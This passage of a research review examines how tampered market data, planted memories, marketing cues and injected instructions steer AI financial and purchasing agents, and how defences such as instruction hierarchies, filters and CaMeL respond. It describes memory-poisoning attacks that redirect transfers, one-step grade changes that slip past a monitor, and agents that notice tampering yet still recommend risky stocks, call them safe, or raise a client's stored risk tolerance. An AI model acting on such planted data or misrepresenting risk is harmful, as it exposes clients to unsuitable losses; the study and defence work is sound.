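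Developers of recommendation systems more often use a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It gives each product points for relevance, counts products lower down the list for less, and divides the total by the best total possible. Suppose a cautious client's agent can choose two of these four funds:

| Fund | Risk grade | Relevance points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
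| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 2 |

In the simplest version of the score, a product in first place earns its full points and one in second place earns 63% of them. Recommending A and then B earns 3 + 0.63 × 2, or 4.26 points, and so does recommending C and then D. The best possible total is 4.89, from A and C, so both lists score 0.87 (4.26 / 4.89), even though both funds in the second list are too risky for the client. A safety-penalised score gives no points to any product above the client's risk band, so the second list scores zero while the first keeps all its points.

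The experiment produced the same pattern. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from the clean sessions and the second from the altered ones.

| Model | Violation rate with altered data | Ordinary ranking score | Safety-penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.6% | 0.744, 0.723 | 0.467, 0.290 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.0% | 0.691, 0.722 | 0.508, 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.3% | 0.728, 0.727 | 0.443, 0.333 |
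| Gemma 3 12B | 87.4% | 0.651, 0.707 | 0.383, 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 0.692, 0.700 | 0.384, 0.305 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 67.8% | 0.656, 0.673 | 0.505, 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 0.654, 0.632 | 0.278, 0.272 |

The ordinary score rose for four of the seven models when the data was false. The penalised score fell by more than a fifth for every model except Qwen2.5-7B, which started with the lowest score. Wu and colleagues report drops of 26% to 49%, including for Qwen2.5-7B. Their figures probably differ because they averaged ratios instead of comparing the averages shown here.

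The researchers checked whether the ordinary score stayed high only because the risky stocks in this list happened to be relevant. They reassigned the grades so that the riskiest stocks were the least relevant, and Claude's ordinary score still fell by only about 5% when they altered the data.

A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. It covers eight models and reports violation rates of 65% to 99%. Agents with clean data also made many unsuitable recommendations, so the false data did not cause all of these violations. In the earlier version, which covers seven models, violation rates with clean data ranged from 46% to 78%. Claude's was 78.3%, and the false data raised it by about 14 points.

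Violation rates with clean data are high partly because the list was so short. Only four of the 10 stocks were within a cautious client's band, and a single stock above it made the whole turn a violation. Also, six of the 10 users picked stocks in the first five turns that implied a higher risk tolerance than they had stated. When Wu and colleagues used that implied tolerance instead, Claude's violation rate with altered data was 64.8%, and rates with clean data were lower across the models. But a user's picks aren't necessarily a better standard, since *Conv-FinRe* warns that choices are a noisy guide to people's goals.

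A yes-or-no measure also doesn't show how unsuitable the advice was. A list with one stock slightly above the client's risk band counts the same as a list of only speculative stocks. Wu and colleagues therefore also weighted violations by how far the risk exceeded the band. This severity score rose for all seven models when the data was false.

### Which false data mattered

Wu and colleagues tested the alterations separately on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find out which had the most effect. They measured how much the ranked lists from two sessions differed, where 0 means identical lists. Even two clean sessions differed by 0.174, because Claude's answers vary from run to run.

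| What the researchers altered | Difference from the clean session | Violation rate | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.174 | 78.3% | 1.383 |
| Headlines | 0.176 | 78.7% | 1.361 |
| Volatility, past falls and expected returns | 0.240 | 83.9% | 1.413 |
| Risk grades, fully reversed | 0.224 | 84.3% | 1.487 |
| Risk grades by at most one, with smaller changes to the other figures | 0.233 | 93.9% | 1.548 |
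| Everything | 0.384 | 92.6% | 1.652 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that slanted headlines alone made the recommendations drift. The evidence for this is weak, because the recommendations differed from those in a clean session by almost the same amount as two clean sessions differed from each other. Their statistical test appears to compare the difference with zero, which random variation alone would exceed. The headlines also had almost no effect on the violation rate, and the severity score was slightly lower than in the clean session.

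This result is quite different from Wang and Saxena's, in which a single false event usually changed a trade. One likely reason is that the headlines here relabelled familiar stocks as safe or volatile, which the agent could check against accurate figures. A trading agent has no such figures for checking a report of an invented arrest.

Small changes to the risk grades are more worrying. An attack that moved grades by no more than one step, made modest changes to the other figures and added no false headlines raised the violation rate about as much as the full attack, which altered everything. The violations were less severe, with the severity score rising about 60% as much as in the full attack.

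The researchers also tested a simple monitor that raises an alarm when a grade differs from a trusted list by more than one step. It detected the full reversal in every turn but none of the one-step changes. A monitor that required an exact match would have detected those too, but it could raise many false alarms because two honest rating firms may well grade the same fund one step apart.

When Wu and colleagues altered the data feed in about half of the turns, Claude's violation rate was 90.9%, close to the 92.6% it reached with constant tampering.

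### Noticing the tampering and recommending the stock anyway

Wu and colleagues found that no agent openly questioned the reliability of its data in 1,563 turns with altered data. When an agent cited a risk grade that the researchers had changed, it repeated the false grade 80% of the time. They report the same two results over 1,840 turns in the later version of the paper.

Claude came closest to detecting the false data. In about five of its 230 turns, its reasoning mentioned that the grades looked reversed, but it then relied on the false volatility figures. When it cited Tesla's false grade of 1, it usually described 1 as the highest risk. It apparently had prior information that Tesla was a risky stock, and it reinterpreted the scale instead of treating the grade as wrong.

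Claude also called risky stocks safe, stable or something similar in 69% of the relevant turns, compared with 14% for Qwen2.5-7B. Claude's explanation would probably have reassured a client who read it before approving a trade. More capable models generally had higher violation rates in this experiment, perhaps because they follow their data more faithfully, though the models also differed in size and training.

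Wu and colleagues do not regard this trust as a malfunction. Developers tell such agents to rely on their tools because a model's knowledge of the market is out of date, and an agent that rejected data whenever it was unexpected would make other mistakes.

*Sell Me This Stock* describes several attempts to make the models less likely to accept false data. Asking a model to check its own answer failed because the check used the same false data. Asking it to compare the data with what it had learned in training detected the tampering much better, and one leading model flagged it in 99% to 100% of turns. But that model's recommendations were no more suitable overall, because it still recommended the stocks after flagging the data.

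The models' internal activations also differed between hostile and random alterations, but intervening on those activations recovered less than 6% of the lost safety. A warning from the model therefore protects the client only if another part of the system acts on it.

### How far the data experiment applies

The main test was deliberately extreme. It reversed the grades of every stock and adjusted the other figures to match, which would require control of a data provider or the connection to it. An outsider who wants to sell one fund would more likely try to change only that fund's rating. The one-step test is closer to this, but it also altered many stocks at once, so the experiments reveal little about how well an agent would resist a single false rating among many true ones.

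The list of 10 stocks biases the results in both directions. It raised the violation rate on clean data, which left less room for false data to raise it further. But it also gave the agent few safe stocks to choose from, whereas a real adviser could choose from thousands of funds, including many safe enough for a cautious client.

The researchers replayed the users' original messages word for word, so the users could not react to bad advice. A real client who had asked for safe stocks might object to seeing Tesla on the list. The seven-model version also tested the alterations one at a time only on Claude, so other models may, for example, be more sensitive to headlines.

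### A false entry in the client's profile

Suppose a client wants $60,000 for a house deposit in five years, and her agent sets her monthly savings from her stored profile. In an account that pays 4% a year, compounded monthly, she needs to save about $905 a month. If someone changes the stored horizon from five years to ten, the agent will save only $407 a month, and she will have about $27,000 after five years.

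The false horizon leaves the account $33,000 short after five years because it changes all 60 monthly payments, whereas a false message that persuaded the agent to skip one payment would leave it at most about $1,100 short. About $29,900 of the $33,000 stayed in her current account, so she may still have it. But she would have had no reason to avoid spending it, because the agent would have kept telling her that she was on track.

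If the profile overstated her risk tolerance, the agent would put more of her savings into shares at every review. If it listed her goal as retirement instead of a house deposit, locking the money in a pension could seem reasonable. In each case the agent would calculate correctly from the profile it had, and an outsider who benefited would not need to influence the agent again.

A false profile can also defeat the usual suitability check. When the market data is false, checking a recommendation against an accurate record of the client's risk band still reveals that it is unsuitable. But if someone raises the recorded band, an unsuitable fund passes any check that relies on the altered profile. Wu and colleagues could still count such cases because they kept each user's original band, and a broker would need a similar copy to detect them.

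The agent may also corrupt the profile without anyone planting an entry. In one of Wu and colleagues' conversations, false data led Claude to recommend Amazon and Simon Property Group to a cautious user, and the software saved those recommendations under "recent decisions". By the third turn, Claude had treated them as evidence that the user was accepting more risk and raised her stored risk tolerance from low to moderate. In the clean session, her stored tolerance was still low.

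In the twelfth turn, the user said she was feeling more aggressive. Claude raised her risk tolerance to moderate in the clean session and to high in the altered one, and the gap lasted until the end. Repairing the data feed after the second turn would not have corrected her profile.

For another cautious user, all seven models had raised the stored risk tolerance by the tenth turn of the altered sessions. GPT-5.2 had also replaced the goal of steady income with long-term growth and building wealth, although its first recommendations had been the safest of the three described in detail. These results cover only one user and have no matching record from the clean sessions, so some of the changes might have happened without false data.

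### Attempts to plant memories

Companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) looked at links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including finance. Most people would have seen only a button offering an AI summary of a web page, but clicking it also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. One attempt was meant to make a financial blog the assistant's preferred source on cryptocurrency and finance.

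All of the attempts came from real businesses, not known criminals. The businesses tried to change the assistant's view of them, not of the user. Microsoft counted the attempts but did not measure how often they worked. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

Researchers have shown that an attacker can plant false records in an AI agent's memory without direct access to where the memory is stored. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, a method called MINJA used ordinary questions to get false records into memory more than 95% of the time, and its attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are now old, and later researchers noted that the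 test conditions were ideal for the attacker.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, Financial Cryptography 2026) measured how false memories affect agents once planted. The researchers gave agents 166 cryptocurrency tasks, such as transfers, trades and votes. In one set of runs, they placed a malicious instruction in the material the agent looked up. In another, they placed the same core text in its memory as a record of past actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable of the four models, almost never followed the instruction in the looked-up material but carried out the attacker's goal in 55.1% of the runs with false memories.

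The comparison favoured prompt injection, since Patlan and colleagues used the most effective injection wording from earlier research but introduced the false memories with a neutral phrase. They suggest that an instruction in a web page looks like an attempt to take control, while a false memory looks like something the agent has already accepted. Detectors built for prompt injection were also vulnerable to false memories, and the best of three missed about half of them.

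In a separate demonstration, Patlan and colleagues used ElizaOS, an open-source framework for cryptocurrency agents that shares one memory among many users. A message on the chat service Discord left a false record in that memory, and when a user later asked the agent on X to make a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. The transfer was on a test network, so nobody lost real money. They also describe how a false record could make an agent place another user's trades with 50 times leverage, which would change that user's risk without directly stealing anything.

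Keeping each client's memory separate would prevent an attack through shared memory, though text that a client's own agent reads could still end up in her profile. Training may also help. After Patlan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of false memories, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, but only in simple, single-step tasks.

### Misleading memories and happy clients

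A memory can mislead an agent without containing an outright lie. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) built sets of memories that mixed sound information with advice that left out important warnings, then asked nine models 108 questions in seven areas, including finance. In one pattern they describe, an agent remembers people's gains from highly leveraged investments but not their losses, and gives overly optimistic advice.

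Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67% of first-round questions with these memories and 27% without them. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 49% with the memories. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if it failed to warn about the risk, a stricter standard than most studies of financial agents use. They combined the results from all seven areas, so there is no separate figure for finance.

Xie and colleagues also simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice. They added the models' answers and this feedback to memory. By the third round, 78% of GPT-5's answers were unsafe, compared with 59% without the feedback.

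Investment clients could easily give this kind of feedback. In the opening example, the woman whose agent held too many shares did better in about 62% of years than she would have under her mandate. If she thanked the agent after each good year, and it treated her thanks as evidence that she liked the risk, an early error in her profile could grow.

Telling the models to be critical of their memories helped somewhat. Giving them web search and a tool to correct false memories helped more, and cut Gemini's first-round rate from 67% to 19%. But web search can only verify general claims, such as that leveraged investments often lose money. To find out when this client needs her money, a model has to ask her or check a record she has approved.

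The security company Forcepoint proposes recording where each memory came from and whether the user confirmed it, according to TechRadar. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the agent would hold back the new one until the user decided. This seems well suited to a client's risk tolerance and time horizon, which rarely change and take only a few seconds to confirm.

Newer models may keep to their goals better than these results suggest. *Inherited Goal Drift* reports that recent models mostly did so in simulated stock trading, even under hostile pressure, but describes this robustness as brittle. Keeping to a goal also doesn't protect a model if the goal it reads from memory is already false.

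### Current data or stored profile

Wu and colleagues also tested whether false data raised the violation rate directly or by corrupting the client profile. In one set of runs, Claude received altered market data, but the researchers reset the profile at every turn to the one from the clean session. The violation rate was 94.8%. In the other set, Claude received clean data but used the profile from the altered session, and the rate was 83.0%. The rate in the clean session was 78.3%, so the altered data added 16.5 percentage points and the altered profile added 4.7.

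*Sell Me This Stock* reports that false data in the current turn alone produced 95% of the violations. This figure overstates the contrast between current data and memory, because many of those violations would have happened anyway. In the seven-model version, Claude's clean sessions already had 85% as many violations as its fully altered ones. Counting only the added violations, current data still mattered more than memory in this experiment.

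A planted profile could still do harm. The experiment compared a mild change in memory with a drastic change in data. Nobody wrote false entries into the profiles directly, and they changed only when the agent updated them. By the researchers' measure, the profiles in Claude's altered sessions differed from the clean ones by only 17%, whereas the false data reversed the grade of every stock not in the middle of the scale.

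Patlan and colleagues' false memories were much stronger because they were written to cause a particular action, and they often worked. The two studies are compatible if the effect of a false memory depends mainly on its content.

The users in Wu and colleagues' experiment also sent a message every turn, usually explaining which stock they had chosen and why, which gave the agent fresh evidence of what the users wanted. An agent that moves money into savings each month may hear nothing from the client for a year, and would then have to rely on the profile alone.

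### What nobody has tested on savings

None of these experiments tested a savings plan. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, client profiles could list retirement, education, a house or an emergency fund as goals, and a short time horizon as a constraint, but the agents only ranked stocks. Patlan and colleagues tested cryptocurrency transactions, and Xie and colleagues scored written advice. The argument that savers are especially exposed to false memories in an agent therefore rests on arithmetic like that in the house-deposit example, and on evidence from other tasks that agents act on their stored memories.

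The effect could be smaller than calculated if the model detects that a ten-year horizon conflicts with an earlier conversation about buying a house in five years, or if the client notices that her monthly payment has halved. It could also be larger, because someone who has handed over her savings may check them only once a year.

Wu and colleagues' paired method could test this. Researchers could give an agent the same client and accounts twice, changing one entry in the stored profile the second time, and compare how much it saves, where it puts the money and when it allows withdrawals. They could estimate the long-term cost by simulating the following decades, as Choukhmane and colleagues did with ordinary financial advice. They could tell whether the false entry worked from the first month's payment.

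## Sellers' influence on purchasing and procurement agents

A seller can influence a shopping agent by claiming that a product is popular, warning that few are left, presenting a return rate as the share of buyers who kept the product, or paying for a place at the top of the list. Sellers already use these methods on people, and none of them requires falsifying market data, accessing the agent's memory or hiding instructions in the seller's page.

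### What a sentence is worth in dollars

Most experiments count how often an agent picks a product with and without a marketing claim. If each of two claims makes the agent pick the product nearly every time, the counts can't show which claim is stronger. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the effect of each claim, or cue, in money.

They used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, and gave both products in a pair the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. They added one sentence to one product's description, asked a model which product it would recommend, and then raised that product's price in steps of up to 26% while the other price stayed fixed. Each product carried the sentence in half of the trials and appeared first in half. If S(g) is the share of choices that go to the product with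 the sentence when it costs a fraction g more, then:

Price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

The main experiment covered seven models and 113,472 trials. In one condition, a sentence described a pair of headphones as a best-seller with more than 10,000 customers. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended that pair over an equivalent one in all 144 trials when their prices were equal, more than half the time when it was 12% more expensive, and less than half the time when it was 18% more expensive. Drawing a straight line between the last two results gives a price-equivalent of 12.9%, the premium at which GPT-4o would recommend each pair equally often. That is about $17 on a $130 pair, so a seller who charged $10 extra would still win most of the sales.

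| Cue (headphones) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's figure on a $130 pair | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 customers | 1.3% | $2 | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-seller, more than 10,000 customers | 12.9% | $17 | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Top best-seller, more than 100,000 customers | 21.4% | $28 | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | $26 | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Few left in stock | 1.6% | $2 | 0% or less | 0% |
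| Share of buyers who keep it, against share who return it | 22.3% | $29 | 7.6% | 0% |
| A neutral fact | 2.0% | $3 | 0% | 0% |

Six cue conditions each won at least 95% of GPT-4o's choices at equal price, but their price-equivalents, the savings needed to offset them, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A cue can win more choices at equal price than another and still have a smaller price-equivalent. GPT-4o picked the product with few left in stock 95% of the time at equal price, and the one with the favourable return-rate wording 72% of the time. But a saving of about $2 was enough to offset the low-stock cue, compared with about $29 for the return-rate wording.

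These percentages are approximate. The 12.9% combines six pairs of headphones whose individual figures ran from 10% to more than 26%, and rewording the question changed the results for strong cues by up to eight points. GPT-4o is an old model, so the method is more useful today than the exact prices.

### Why models differ

A cue's price-equivalent depends on how strongly the cue attracts the model and how strongly the model reacts to price, and the simplest calculation divides the first by the second. Claude Sonnet usually chose the expert-recommended headphones at equal price but switched once they cost slightly more. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price. It also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%, so its results mainly reflect insensitivity to price.

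Buecheler and colleagues separately tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. For Jev, only the strongest popularity claim was worth much, at 15.4%. A seller therefore can't assume a sentence that works on one model will work on another.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues ran a broader comparison, called ABxLab, in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). Agents built on 17 models opened two product pages in an online shop and put one of the products in the basket. The researchers sometimes added a line under a product's title, such as an expert endorsement, a best-seller claim or an offer of free shipping. Thirty people also chose between the same products.

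The added line raised a product's chance of selection by 9.9 percentage points among people, 13.4 for GPT-5 and 37.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Nine of the 17 models reacted less than the people did, but most models were far more sensitive than people to star ratings. When both products had the same rating and price, the line's effect on GPT-5 rose to 53.3 points. Agents seem to rely on such claims most when the page gives them little other information for choosing between products.

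In these experiments, a model that followed a cue may still have made a good choice. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used shopping requests from its benchmark, BiasRecBench, in which one product met every requirement and each alternative missed one. Adding a popularity claim to a worse product cut accuracy from 86% to 66.5% for GPT-4o and from 84% to 55.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

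Marketing claims about flash sales and low stock cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points but hardly affected the other three leading models. This drop is compatible with the headphone experiment, where scarcity influenced GPT-4o only as much as a $2 difference in price. Some of the marketing claims also advertised a large discount, and even a cue with a small effect can determine the choice between closely matched products.

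In the same benchmark's hiring task, the effect of a false endorsement depended on how close the candidates were. It cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points when the best candidate beat the others on one of three criteria, but had almost no effect when the best candidate led on two. If purchasing works the same way, such cues will mostly shift sales between products of similar value, which costs each client little but can be worth a lot to a seller.

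### Order and placement

A product's position on a page can influence agents more than the seller's text. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine imitation marketplaces in which each request had a single best product. One version favoured other products through eight common sales methods, including sponsored slots, biased rankings, scarcity messages and fees that appeared late. A neutral version had the same products and true prices. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version with the sales methods.

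The researchers also tested each method separately on GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning. Its rate of best purchases fell from 100% to 63% with sponsored slots, 75% with biased rankings and 83% with late fees. The other five methods, which included scarcity and popularity messages, each lowered the rate by at most 10 percentage points. In another test, agents never bought an inferior product in its usual position, but bought it in 48 of 60 runs after the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot. The agents had opened its page in 45 of the 60 runs before the move, so greater visibility explains only part of the change.

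More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of finding the best product under all eight methods from 52% to 90% in tests with about 70 products per request. With 2,112 products, the model at the same high-reasoning setting found the best one in 90% of runs in a neutral marketplace but in none of 50 runs in a biased one. In every failed run, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product. They varied the tag and the product's position independently, but an advertiser who buys a slot gets both, and the benefit of the position can outweigh the penalty for the tag.

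The best position for a product also depends on the model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column of a results page, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom. Telling agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and it remained when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page.

A seller can gain by answering quickly when offers arrive one after another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents negotiated with agents for restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. In the headphone experiment, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price to the highly price-sensitive models. Those models saw both offers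 at once, whereas an agent that accepts the first proposal may never compare it with another.

### Business purchases

Large companies use AI agents in procurement. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart has deployed agents from the software company Pactum for minor contracts across thousands of suppliers, and Boeing and BP use other firms' systems to manage procurement negotiations. The paper tests general-purpose models in supply-chain bargaining and deliberately leaves out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that surround deployed systems. Experiments on a model alone may therefore overstate what a supplier could gain from a company with good controls.

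Agents also choose software tools for their own work, which resembles procurement because a tool either meets a task's requirements or doesn't. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models a request and two tool listings of the kind that providers write for public directories. Adding praise that made no checkable claim raised a tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification helped about as much as a single superlative. When the listings were identical, both models chose the first one more often, by a margin of 72 percentage points.

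Praise also led the models to pick tools that could not do the job. One request called for emailing 120 recipients, but the praised service allowed only three. Across four tasks with such numerical limits, praise raised nano's choice of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise.

The worst results came from a task involving a 300 MB file, where one tool's limit was 5 MB and the other's was 2 GB. Nano chose the inadequate tool in half of the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Mixed units may have made the comparison harder, but there were too few tasks to establish the cause. When the listings showed limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, nano chose correctly in 88% of trials across the four numerical tasks, up from 49%.

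A wrong choice here costs the buyer far more than slightly overpaying for headphones, because she pays for something she cannot use. Suppliers of industrial equipment also describe capacity, speed and tolerance in numbers, often in different units. An agent comparing their quotes could make the same mistake, but the experiment covered only software tools.

### Buying now, failure rates and running costs

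Sellers use scarcity messages to press buyers to act now. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats scarcity and urgency as aspects of the same problem, and models time pressure by comparing the time available with the time a decision requires. An agent that can read a hundred listings a minute should rarely be short of time, so a low-stock warning gives it little reason to stop comparing them.

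Experiments have tested whether scarcity changes which product an agent picks. In the headphone trials, GPT-4o favoured the scarce product at equal price, while Claude Sonnet chose it only 19% of the time. But every trial required a recommendation, so the results don't show whether scarcity makes an agent buy today instead of next month. If it did, a company that pays 13% a year for capital and buys a $20,000 machine three months early would lose about $600.

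There is better evidence that promotions shorten an agent's search. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents took fewer steps when shopping and car rental pages carried discount or best-seller badges. A shorter search does not necessarily mean a higher discount rate, since the agent may believe it has found a good enough product.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, let agents ask the client before buying or decline to buy. They also asked 15 people, including two researchers on the study, how far they would let an agent go in the same situations. When information about the product was weak, a scarcity message made people want the agent to be more cautious. The 16 models often bought the product even after reporting that they lacked the evidence they needed. This shows that agents can buy too early, but it doesn't establish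 that urgency was the reason.

In the return-rate comparison, one product's page gave the share of buyers who kept it, nine in ten, and the other's gave the share who returned it, one in ten. The return rates were the same, so the wording should not have mattered, but GPT-4o valued the difference in wording at about $29 on a $130 item. A risk-neutral buyer would pay only about $13 to remove a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole $130, so GPT-4o probably reacted to the wording without calculating the risk. GPT-4o was not asked to estimate how often each product would fail, so the experiment can't show whether the wording changed its beliefs about the risk or its attitude to risk. It also doesn't show that the effect would carry over to the failure rate of a machine or the default rate of a bond.

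Sellers can advertise a low price that leaves out later costs. In the marketplace tests by Li and colleagues, search results sometimes showed the price of a basic version, while the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product page. When this was the only method used, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, each time choosing the product with the incomplete advertised price.

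Those costs appeared before the purchase, whereas running costs build up over years. In the earlier example of two machines, the seller of the cheaper one could display its price prominently and put its energy use in a separate document. An agent that read only the first page would underestimate the better machine's savings. This is an inference from the late-fee result, since the experiment included no long-term costs.

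### When a popularity claim is evidence

An agent that pays more for a best-seller may have a good reason. Suppose half of all headphones are durable, and that 30% of the durable ones become best-sellers but only 10% of the others do. A true best-seller claim then raises the chance that a pair is durable from 50% to 75%. If durability is worth $40 to the client, a pair with that claim is worth $10 more to her, and an agent that ignored the claim would serve her worse.

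Some results suggest models do treat such claims as evidence. An endorsement from coffee experts was worth 21.6% of a coffee machine's price to GPT-4o, while one from audio experts was worth 1.9%. GPT-4o also gave almost no weight to whether a page gave the same popularity figure as a percentage or a fraction.

One reason to discount the claims is that sellers can make them for free. If every seller can call a product a best-seller, the label no longer separates durable headphones from the rest, and its value to the client falls from $10 to nothing. The products in each pair also had the same number of ratings, so GPT-4o had independent evidence that they were about equally popular. This makes a premium of $17 or $28 for an unverified sentence seem hard to justify. Some of the other effects cannot be defended as responses to evidence, because the order of a list and the choice between "kept"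 and "returned" give no information about the product.

A sensible agent would therefore weigh a claim by its source and by whether the agent can verify it. Sales figures from the marketplace deserve more weight than the same figures from the seller, and a best-seller label deserves less when the product has too few ratings to support it. But Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that ratings often track objective quality poorly.

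### Where advertising becomes steering

One way to separate advertising from steering is to ask whether the seller told the truth. Buecheler and colleagues use this as their ethical test and assume that every sentence they tested was true of its product. Truthfulness is a reasonable minimum for sellers, and it rules out the invented awards, reviews and health warnings about rivals that Bansal and colleagues tested. These false claims won extra payments from some smaller models but almost none from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

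But accurate wording can still harm the client. The return-rate wording was accurate on both pages and could still have cost her $29. If her instructions were to buy the cheapest headphones with certain features, the wording led the agent to depart from them, although the seller did not lie. Conversely, a false popularity claim for a product the agent would have chosen anyway is dishonest but doesn't change the decision.

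Li and colleagues instead draw the boundary by intent. They distinguish an attack, which deliberately tries to compromise the agent, from a marketplace that works as designed but whose interests conflict with the user's. The client loses the same amount either way, but the distinction matters for deciding whom to blame. A regulator would reasonably treat a hidden instruction more severely than a sponsored slot.

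Honest sellers can also tailor their pages to agents. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite product descriptions using data on competitors' sales, which raised market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model doing the shopping. In the headphone study, twelve truthful rewrites of one description had price-equivalents from 2.3% to 8.0%. A seller who refuses to tailor pages this way may lose sales to one who does, even with a better product.

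Labelling paid promotion can make agents less likely to choose the promoted option. In Wang's tests of tool listings, a "Sponsored" label cut the choice of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models. Labels may do less to protect a client who relies on an agent's advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots promote randomly selected books to people choosing one to keep. People picked a promoted book 61% of the time without a label and 56% with a label and a warning, compared with 22% when they used an ordinary search page that placed such books near the top. The researchers had told the chatbots to persuade, so the experiment resembles a provider with a conflict of interest more than an outside seller. The result still suggests that a client who reads an agent's argument for a product may not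 notice whose interests it serves.

Clients can partly control how much weight an agent gives expert recommendations by stating their own preferences. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the added lines had almost no effect. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed them almost regardless of price and rating. A client who wants expert opinion only to break ties would therefore need to say so precisely, and the agent might still treat it as decisive.

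## Technical defences and human approval

A client's instructions protect her only if the agent still follows them after reading text written by third parties. Some defences examine that text, some restrict the agent's plan, and others check the data or the finished order. A defence that works well against planted instructions may do nothing against false evidence.

### Training and filters

Developers train models to rank instructions by where they come from. In OpenAI's ranking, the system message comes first, followed by the application's developer, the user and finally anything a tool returns, such as a web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express this as a rule about sets of acceptable responses. If B is the set that higher-ranking messages allow and C is the set that the next message allows, the model should choose its response from:

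B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and B if they don't

Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks while another model wrote conflicting instructions, tested them on GPT-5-Mini and revised them. The share of responses that followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. Scores on science and maths questions held steady, but the model's win rate in chat against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

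Taken literally, the rule still allows some steering. If a client asks for a bond fund and a web page tells the agent to buy one particular bond fund, the two instructions are compatible, so the agent may follow both. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which text from a tool has no authority to give instructions. The 32 model configurations it tested met this standard 69.6% of the time on average. Models usually refused to close other customers' support tickets (94.0%), but they resisted planted text telling them to misreport what a source said only 45.4% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to steering because an adviser's main job is to report and weigh what it has read.

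Results differed widely between the models behind these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in this test, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's later Opus 5 did the same in 129 browser scenarios. But attackers eventually succeeded against Opus 4.6 in most cases when it operated a computer through the screen.

Filters examine text before the agent acts on it. PromptArmor, for example, uses a separate model to find and delete injected instructions. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that such filters give partial protection but no guarantee, because attackers can write text that the filter does not recognise. The two-cent transfer to a Bunq customer got past the bank's filters in this way. A filter that looks for instructions will also let false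 news through.

### Fixing the plan before reading the web

Instead of relying on a model to recognise bad instructions, a developer can prevent outside text from changing the plan. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It works in three steps:

1. A planning model reads only the client's request and writes a short program, for example to look up five bond funds, compare their fees and buy the cheapest.
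2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted pages and extracts values such as each fund's fee.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the tags against a set of rules before each action.

As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the second model can only alter a value. If a fund's page contains an instruction to send money elsewhere, the agent does not follow it, because the program has no such step.

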